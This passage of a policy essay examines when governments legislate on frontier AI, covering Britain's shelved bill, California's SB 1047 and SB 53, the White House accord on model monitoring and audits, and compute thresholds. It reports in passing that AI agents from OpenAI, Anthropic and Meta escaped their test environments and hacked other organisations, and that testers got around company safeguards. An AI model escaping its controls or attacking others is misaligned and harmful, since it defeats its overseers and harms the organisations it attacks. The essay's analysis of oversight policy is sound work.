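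That same month, Donald Trump won the American presidential election. Anonymous Labour sources later told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please his administration. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may also have feared losing investment from companies that could easily invest elsewhere. In either case, the government already had a proposal when it lost the political will to pass it.

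#### What the British institute can do without a law

The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up with £100 million around the time of the summit, continued after the opportunity to legislate had passed. Because it can't compel companies to do anything, it is a good test of whether a government can influence developers without passing a law.

The institute has at least gained access to companies' models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it worked as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model, though he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they had strengthened their safeguards after the institute's testers found ways around them.

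However, companies want to fix such weaknesses anyway, and the fixes are usually cheap. If the institute found a danger that could delay a profitable model by six months, it would have much less influence, because the company could ignore the finding or stop sharing its models. The industry body techUK calls the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally and lobbied for its budget to grow (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). Companies might well like a tester that is useful to them and can't stop them. In its autumn 2026 Budget, the government gave the institute another £120 million, partly to develop safety standards (LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*).

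The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, may have more influence on ministers than on developers. In November 2026 it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Campaigners had given similar warnings for years, but a prime minister can more easily act on a warning from his own experts.

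The government has also begun to seek legal powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would let Britain demand access as well as ask for it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government that same month as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

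#### The American executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI just before the Bletchley summit. It required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. By July 2024, agencies had finished every action due within 270 days, according to the White House's own announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The announcement describes the agencies' work but doesn't measure whether it made anyone safer.

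The order was possible because a president can act without Congress, which had shown interest in AI legislation but had not passed any. It also depended on the president's support, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months.

Two parts of Biden's policy survived. State legislators kept the order's compute threshold, and the American AI safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus (2025) writes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the center's new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

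#### California's two bills

SB 1047 got further than Britain's bill, passing California's legislature in August 2024. It was a detailed proposal, and most legislators accepted that there was a problem. But its opponents, who included smaller AI companies and academics who favour open-source software, mostly kept opposing it even after substantial concessions (Leicht, 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*). Support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down for the union's own benefit.

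Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they published a report that favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Wiener used these ideas in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

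SB 1047 would have required a written safety protocol and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers. SB 53 kept versions of these provisions but dropped or weakened the parts that would have constrained developers most, such as the shutdown requirement. This weaker bill had enough political support to become law, unlike SB 1047.

### Whether the window was too small

Shortly after Trump's election, Leicht wrote that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He doubted that two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely by 2028, and he thought the campaigning had created an organised opposition that would be more effective next time.

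One of Leicht's reasons was that advocates had sought rules for abilities AI didn't yet have. Companies face the costs of such rules at once, while voters see no benefit for years. Early warnings can also make later ones less credible. Some policymakers became more alarmed about AI-made pathogens than the evidence justified, then trusted the advocates less when researchers found that the current risk was limited. Leicht would rather have used the opportunity to build, fund and legally protect the safety institutes.

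On a contrary reading, the defeated bills were useful because legislators reused their text. Most of SB 53's main duties came from SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53. This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists often have to repeat an idea for years before politicians accept it. The stronger opposition that Leicht expected also did not stop SB 53 from becoming law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed.

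These views are compatible. The window was too small for SB 1047 to become law, and the bill probably made SB 53 easier to write. Leicht's doubt about a comprehensive law still looks reasonable, because the three state laws are mostly about transparency.

Leicht's own alternative has had mixed results. The American institute had no statute to protect it, and the new administration changed its name and mission within months. Leicht had recommended putting the institutes into law, but that would have required votes in Congress, and advocates didn't have the votes for regulation either.

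Trump's election was only one reason governments became less likely to legislate. In 2022 France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was opposing such rules together with Germany and Italy. In the meantime the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that high compliance costs could kill it. Kraus also points to lobbying by larger companies, competition with China and growing evidence that AI was profitable. The catastrophes people had warned about in 2023 also hadn't happened, which made it easier for governments to turn to other issues.

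Leicht admitted that his case for waiting would be weaker if AI became dangerous without serious warnings first. In 2024 he gave AI agents able to escape their users as an example of technology that didn't yet exist. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, with no known deaths, so governments got the kind of warning his argument relied on.

### The window of 2026

The Hugging Face attack gave politicians a concrete problem, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also left their test environments and hacked other organisations. Insiders then made the problem harder to dismiss. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that a former Anthropic researcher accused developers of "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development to leave more time for safety measures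 and independent evaluations. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support.

The politics was less favourable. Trump replied two days later that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. On September 15, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to legislate immediately in response to these "warning shots". That week the House left a day early for a recess that lasted through the elections.

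In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act was split into separate bills because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it as a whole. In July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety part, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. Representative Obernolte hoped the House could vote on a combined bill in December, but his co-author was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the start of that month.

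#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and have independent board committees oversee these controls. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so companies could choose lenient ones.

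The administration met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on a schedule, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date. If the companies keep to this schedule, outside auditors could start work about a year before Illinois law requires audits.

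The accord could also gain some legal force. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. An accident victim might then argue in court that a developer was careless not to have an outside auditor.

#### The elections and the new Congress

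In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and will be able to promote his ideas in Congress.

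The campaign spending is harder to interpret. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. The groups opposed each other directly in the New York primary of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

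The result isn't clearly a mandate for frontier laws either. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two subjects. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that the closest AI came to being on the ballot was in local votes on data centres. Cato is a libertarian think tank that tends to oppose regulation, but its point is fair, because somebody who votes against a data centre over noise or electricity prices may have no opinion on whether OpenAI needs an auditor.

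Democrats can't pass an ordinary law alone, because they need 60 votes to end a Senate filibuster, and so at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, including at least 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched on November 19 with 26 founding members. Seven of them are Republicans, as is one of the three co-chairs, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). The caucus plans to endorse bills and to have developers and experts brief members soon after an incident. This could help Congress act faster in a crisis, but a caucus can't pass a bill or force a vote on one.

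Supporters could instead attach safety rules to a bill that the president is reluctant to veto, as members of both parties are trying to do by adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill. But Democrats are also divided over who should handle AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority. The states may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more.

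#### Enacted and promised

By early December, the July incidents had led to many more promises than laws.

| Measure | Latest known status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Set up a framework for safety verifiers and a registry of AI auditors |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
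| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision | Federal safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Governor Newsom's recommendations | Published November 18 | Safety standards, independent tests, emergency shutdown orders |
| Clause in Britain's cyber security bill | Proposed in October | Power to inspect AI companies and test their systems |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Planned for its G20 presidency in 2027 | International agreement on human control of AI |

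### Whether to prepare a law before the crisis

If windows are short, advocates should have their proposals ready before one opens. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, argues for this with three American examples. In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, based largely on a three-page plan that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. After the September 11 attacks, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act.

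These are all cases in which a law passed, so they can't show how often prepared proposals fail, as SB 1047 did. The proposals in all three cases also came from inside the government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so they are weak evidence that outside advocates can do the same. The cyberattack law passed more than a year after the hack, which suggests that some windows stay open long enough to write a new bill.

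California's response to the Hugging Face attack supports the advice better. The legislature passed two bills on outside checks that were already pending, but doesn't appear to have acted on OpenAI's late request to extend SB 53. In Washington, by contrast, members of both parties had bills ready, but the House adjourned without passing them. Having bills ready therefore helps most when the politics is favourable and time is short.

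Laws written after an accident may also fit that accident too closely. For example, the definition of a serious incident that OpenAI proposed to California almost describes what its own agents had just done. The next disaster could instead involve a model that never leaves its test environment but helps somebody make a biological weapon. The White House accord is broader because companies are also supposed to monitor biological and chemical risks.

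A proposal written long before a crisis may not fit it. In 2008 the US Treasury planned to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, but within weeks it was buying shares in the banks themselves, which it could do because the law gave it wide discretion. This is an argument for letting an AI regulator update the rules, as New York has done with incident reporting, although a regulator can also use wide discretion badly.

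### Whether the accord uses up the pressure

People may feel that they have dealt with a problem once companies have signed an accord, which is one reason Kingdon gives for policy windows closing. Suppose that a federal law would cut the risk by 10% and has a 30% chance of passing. If the accord lowers that chance to 20%, the expected risk reduction from the law falls from 3% to 2%. The accord is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 1% itself. These numbers are invented, but a weak accord can be harmful in this way even if every company keeps to it.

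Voluntary commitments have led to law in some cases but not others. Biden's executive order built on promises that 15 companies had made to the White House, and the American state laws require much of what developers promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. But in Britain, the companies' agreement to let the government test their models was still voluntary three years later, and ministers had less reason to legislate quickly while the companies were cooperating.

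The accord doesn't seem to have ended the pressure for a law so far. Since companies signed it, Newsom has published his recommendations, the House caucus has formed, and Trahan has been making the FRONTIER Act stricter. But Republicans who oppose a law can now argue that the companies are already submitting to audits. The strength of that argument will depend partly on whether the companies meet their deadlines and whether outsiders can see what the auditors find.

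## Whether a law passed early has more influence than one passed late

Governments deciding whether to legislate early or wait face a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but can't foresee which harms it will need to prevent. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as writing that by the time the need for change is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". The paper adds that he didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable and that he favoured rules that adapt to new evidence.

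*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) pairs the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The dilemma is mainly about ignorance, but the pacing problem can occur without it, since a parliament that knew exactly which harms were coming could still take three years to pass a bill.

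There are historical examples for and against regulating a technology early. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) lists early rules that critics blame for holding back the first cars, and pollution rules that may have protected large companies from smaller ones. It also lists weak early regulation of nuclear power, which may have given people a false sense of security before accidents turned them against it. An example in favor of regulating early is that companies sold radioactive drinks for years before anyone stopped them. Percy and colleagues, most of whom worked for a gambling software company, doubt that anyone will ever be sure whether early regulation helps AI.

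Late regulation can still help. Eguiluz and colleagues report that in 1959 an American or Canadian air passenger had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The odds are now about 1 in 29 million, after decades of stricter rules and better aircraft. But investigators can learn from each plane crash before the next one, and governments might not be able to do the same after a catastrophe caused by AI.

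### A rule for deciding when to act

The choice comes down to a comparison. A government should act now if

H + L > E

where H is the harm that a law would avert during the delay, L is the added difficulty of legislating later, and E is the cost of the mistakes that waiting would avoid.

L is large if companies and their customers come to depend on whatever the law would restrict, or if the industry becomes better at lobbying. It is largest for open-weight models, because no later law can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. But L can be negative. The Hugging Face attack made some legislators more supportive of AI safety laws, so a government that had waited until August 2026 might have found it easier to pass one.

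E depends on how long a mistake lasts as well as how bad it is. As an invented example, suppose a government is considering a two-year delay, with H at 3 and L at 4, and that mistakes from acting now would add 2 to E each year until someone corrects them. If the legislature needs five years to amend the law, E is 10 and the government should wait. If a regulator can correct the mistakes after one year, E is 2 and the government should act now. A law that would be premature as a rigid statute can therefore be sensible if officials can amend it.

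#### When delay is much more expensive

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that H can be far larger than governments expect. They treat AI as a complex system, meaning that its behaviour is hard to predict from its many interacting parts alone. A small fault in such a system can spread. If thousands of products run on one model, they may all share its weaknesses, and a fault in a product that controls a power grid or a water plant can harm whatever depends on that grid or plant.

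AI abilities can also appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored 2% on it, and OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%. A government that waits for clear evidence of a dangerous ability may therefore have little time to act before the danger arrives.

Their main argument draws on the study of pandemics. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The harm from waiting multiplies, while the harm from acting early often grows by a steady amount, so delay can do orders of magnitude more harm than early action. For example, if a harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every week, it passes 1,000 after ten weeks. A precaution that does 5 units of harm a week would have done 50 by then.

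Kolt and colleagues limit the argument to risks that are likely to spread quickly and exponentially, and say researchers still have to work out how it applies in particular settings. The argument fits a self-copying AI agent better than a hiring tool that is unfair to a steady number of applicants each month. The harm from acting early could multiply too, if a bad rule holds back a technology whose benefits compound or if other countries copy the rule. The argument is a good reason for governments not to demand certainty before acting, but it doesn't show that any particular AI law is worth passing.

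### Early compared with other countries

An AI law may be called early because it came before other countries' laws, before the technology matured, or before the issue became politically prominent. A law can be early in one of these senses but not the others, and each affects its influence differently.

Governments often hope that being first will make their law the model for others. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* on AI describes the AI Act, which the Council approved in May 2024, as the first of its kind in the world and able to set a global standard. The Act was the first comprehensive AI law, but China's binding measures on generative AI had already taken effect in August 2023. As an earlier section described, few countries have copied the Act, least of all its rules for general-purpose models.

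Supporters of moving first usually point to the GDPR, which Percy and colleagues say has influenced laws in Brazil, China, Japan and some American states. But the GDPR revised an earlier EU law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published principles on data protection in 1980, the EU adopted a directive in 1995, and the GDPR became enforceable only in 2018. Its drafters had about two decades of experience with the directive.

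The EU went from principles to a proposed law about twice as fast for AI as it had for data protection. Percy and colleagues thought in 2021 that this speed raised the risk of ineffective regulation. The Act's limited influence since then fits their worry, but American pressure and other governments' reluctance to burden their companies could also explain it.

New York was the first American state to vote for a frontier AI law, but it ended up copying most of California's wording. The developers were based in California, and its law was the first they had to obey. Being first to impose duties on the companies seems to have given a state more influence than being first to vote.

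### Early compared with the technology

Legislators began work on the EU's AI Act before the technology had matured. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council settled its first position on December 6, 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that lawmakers added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. The Council and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The first duties on general-purpose models applied in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

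The EU's early start helped in one way, because legislators who became worried about general-purpose models in 2023 already had a bill they could add rules to. But the EU was also partly lucky to have been slow, because if it had passed the 2021 text quickly, the new law would not have covered the most important models.

The technology has since changed again. Leicht calls the Act a snapshot of the best and worst assumptions people made about AI in 2023. Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act tacitly assumes that a company can define what its AI system is when it puts it on the market, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each person's responsibility for it is clear. All of these assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, which choose their own steps, use other companies' tools and may act for long periods without anyone checking.

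Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains little about people misusing agents, whereas the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. The Code is newer and easier to revise than the Act, which supports the idea that flexible rules reduce the drawbacks of legislating early. However, the Code applies only to companies that supply general-purpose models, and although most agents count as AI systems under the Act, they don't necessarily count as high-risk ones.

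#### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. First, it can cover more and more models. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training computation rises from 10²⁵ operations, the EU's upper threshold, to 10²⁶, the American states' threshold, in 17 to 20 months. A threshold that covers only the most capable models when a law passes may cover fairly ordinary ones a few years later.

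The threshold also misses more of the dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later. A model trained with that much computation would fall outside the state laws but still inside the EU's strictest tier. Kolt and colleagues note that models have gained new abilities by using more computation when they answer a question. A threshold based on training doesn't count that computation.

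Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but make the second worse. This is a reason to review thresholds often, and also to have another way of covering dangerous models that used little training compute.

### Early compared with public attention

Leicht thinks that laws using a consumer market to influence foreign developers work best the first time a government tries this, and while few voters or senior politicians are watching. Mid-level officials can agree on the details quietly, and companies then build their compliance systems around the law. By the time opponents notice, changing it is troublesome for everyone. He suggests this may be how the GDPR succeeded. With each later attempt, opposition arrives sooner and the new law has less time to become established.

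The American reactions to the Code of Practice and to the EU's fine on Google fit his claim fairly well, because both came quickly. But the American administration had also changed, and a president more hostile to foreign regulation might have fought the EU's first digital law just as hard. Researchers can't separate these explanations with only one sequence of laws to study.

Public attention didn't stop the EU from adding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when AI was constantly in the news. It may well have helped, because most of the policy windows in the previous section opened after something had alarmed people. The effect may depend on whose attention a law attracts. Worried voters at home can help it pass, but worried officials in Washington can respond with tariffs. European legislators would find it difficult to attract the voters' attention without Washington's when the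 law's main targets are famous American companies.

Britain's proposal to inspect foreign AI companies is a partial test of Leicht's claim. Ministers put the power in a clause of a cyber security bill, which is less conspicuous than a separate AI law, although concern about AI was already high. If Parliament passes the clause and Britain uses it without serious American retaliation, the claim will look too strong.

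Low attention also has drawbacks. A law that few people noticed has few people to defend it when companies ask for changes. Leicht himself warns that Americans would take offence at an attempt to regulate their economy by quietly bypassing their voters. He also doesn't think AI will become obscure again, so his claim is more useful for explaining past successes than for advising a government writing a law now.

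### The gap between signature and duty

A law can pass early and still apply late. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about three months before its duties began. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about twelve months before its start date, and Illinois's first audits are due about eighteen months after the governor signed SB 315. (New York's later amendments came only nine months before the start.)

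The length of tasks AI can do is one measure of how much it changes in such a gap. METR estimates this by giving models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an *MIT Technology Review* report of November 20, reports a doubling time of four months in METR's original plot.

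If the doubling time is D months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(g/D) in a gap of g months.

| Duty | Gap | Growth if D = 2 | Growth if D = 4 | Growth if D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Illinois audits | 18 months | 512 times | 23 times | 4.8 times |

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, and a model could do a ten-hour task when each governor signed, newer models would be able to do a 17-hour task when California's duties began, a two-week task when New York's began, and a task of nearly six weeks when Illinois's audits began.

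The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's own data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how METR estimates the time people need to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time between 3.6 and 4.4 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of roughly 7 to 10 over New York's gap and 17 to 32 over Illinois's. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

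It is less certain that the trend applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research tasks its models could do grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. The column for an eight-month doubling time shows a slower trend like this. Newsroom America reports that METR also found, in its update, that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

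Progress could also be speeding up. METR estimated in November that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of abilities had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall to about two months. That is a big assumption, because the estimate covers one company and a different measure. Outsiders also can't check the explanation for the speed-up very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

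Even an accurate growth figure doesn't measure danger. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An eightfold increase could make a harmless model dangerous, or make hardly any difference.

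The gaps matter less for laws that let developers write their own frameworks, because a developer can add a new danger to its framework without waiting for the legislature. Their larger effect is that people go without protection in the meantime. The Hugging Face attack happened about seven months after New York's governor signed the RAISE Act and nearly six months before its duties begin. New York's definition of an incident resembles California's, so the act might not have required OpenAI to report the attack even if its duties had begun. Until they begin, nobody in New York can use the act to ask OpenAI for a report.

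Some delay is useful because companies need time to prepare and Illinois needs enough qualified auditors. But three months was enough in California, where most developers already had the frameworks, and the companies in the White House accord gave themselves about three months to hire auditors.

### The EU's postponement

In 2026, the EU lengthened the gap between passing the AI Act and applying some of its rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since July 27, moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will apply from August 2, 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act that matters most for frontier models, kept their own timetable.

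The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The EU chose fixed new dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. But the delay will have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The EU delayed the first group of high-risk rules by 16 months, so companies have that much longer to sell systems that may never have to comply.

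Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have used the opportunity to fix it. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time. Under the timing rule, a delay lowers E only if legislators use it to learn something and then correct the law.

Some evidence suggests that the Act's reputation abroad has suffered, but there is little evidence that the postponement was the cause. About a year after the Act's adoption, *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, already described the Act's rollout as seemingly on hold. The article argues that Europe's dependence on foreign technology had become a weakness, and that the idea of an AI race was making governments everywhere favour speed. In October 2026 an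 Estonian legal adviser told the heads of IT in Azerbaijan's state institutions that the EU was having significant difficulties with its rules, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Officials who hear this may be less inclined to copy the Act, but neither source shows that a government dropped a bill because of the delay.

The delay could still weaken the Act's influence by postponing evidence of whether its rules work. Other legislatures have mostly borrowed its high-risk categories, which will now take the longest to produce results. A Brazilian legislator will have to wait until at least 2028 for European evidence on such rules. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, so they will produce evidence sooner.

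### Ways to keep a law current

California requires an annual review of SB 53's definitions. This takes little effort and ensures that someone regularly checks the compute threshold, but the review doesn't itself change the law. If the legislature needs another year to act on it, the correction could come two years after the problem arose, and by then time horizons would have grown 64-fold at METR's doubling time. The review also helps only if the reviewers know enough about the models, and they may not learn much from California's incident reports.

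Delegated powers are faster. New York's new office can write further rules without a vote, and the European Commission can amend some parts of the AI Act. Kolt and colleagues observe that such mechanisms usually don't specify what information should lead to a change. They think this vagueness may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. The vagueness also makes it easy for officials to do nothing, or to loosen a rule because a company or a foreign government has complained.

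President Biden's executive order on AI is the extreme case of flexible policy. It left a lot to the agencies' discretion and was easy to update, but his successor could revoke it just as easily. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the law's purpose and minimum duties into the statute and letting officials change only the details, or by letting them only make the rules stricter.

The EU also planned to learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Eguiluz and colleagues count them among the features that make the Act adaptable. Each member state was supposed to have one by August 2026, but the amending law moved that deadline to December 2027 too. This gave the EU more time to improve the high-risk rules but delayed one of its ways of finding problems with them.

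A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When legislators can't agree on changes, an outdated law normally stays in place, but a sunset clause would end it even if most of it still works. This would be a serious danger for a federal AI law in the United States, where 41 senators could block renewal. A safer version would apply only to the details most likely to become outdated. For example, the law could require a regulator to set a new compute threshold every two years, with the old one staying in force until it did.

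Duties that apply only once a model has a given capability address Collingridge's dilemma more directly. A legislature could require strong protection against theft for any model that can carry out a major cyberattack alone, and pass the law before such a model exists. Companies would pay for this protection only if they built such a model. This would partly answer Leicht's complaint that advocates asked companies to bear costs for abilities AI didn't yet have, and the rule wouldn't become outdated as training got cheaper.

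In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The same duty could take effect many months earlier or later depending on whether Naam's figures or METR's were used. Developers also run most of the tests themselves, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on an ability for which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators act on interim test results instead of waiting for final ones, which would mean some false alarms.

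A compute threshold and a capability trigger can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so a law can base the duty to test on that amount. The test results can then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator can also be given the power to order tests of a smaller model that looks dangerous.
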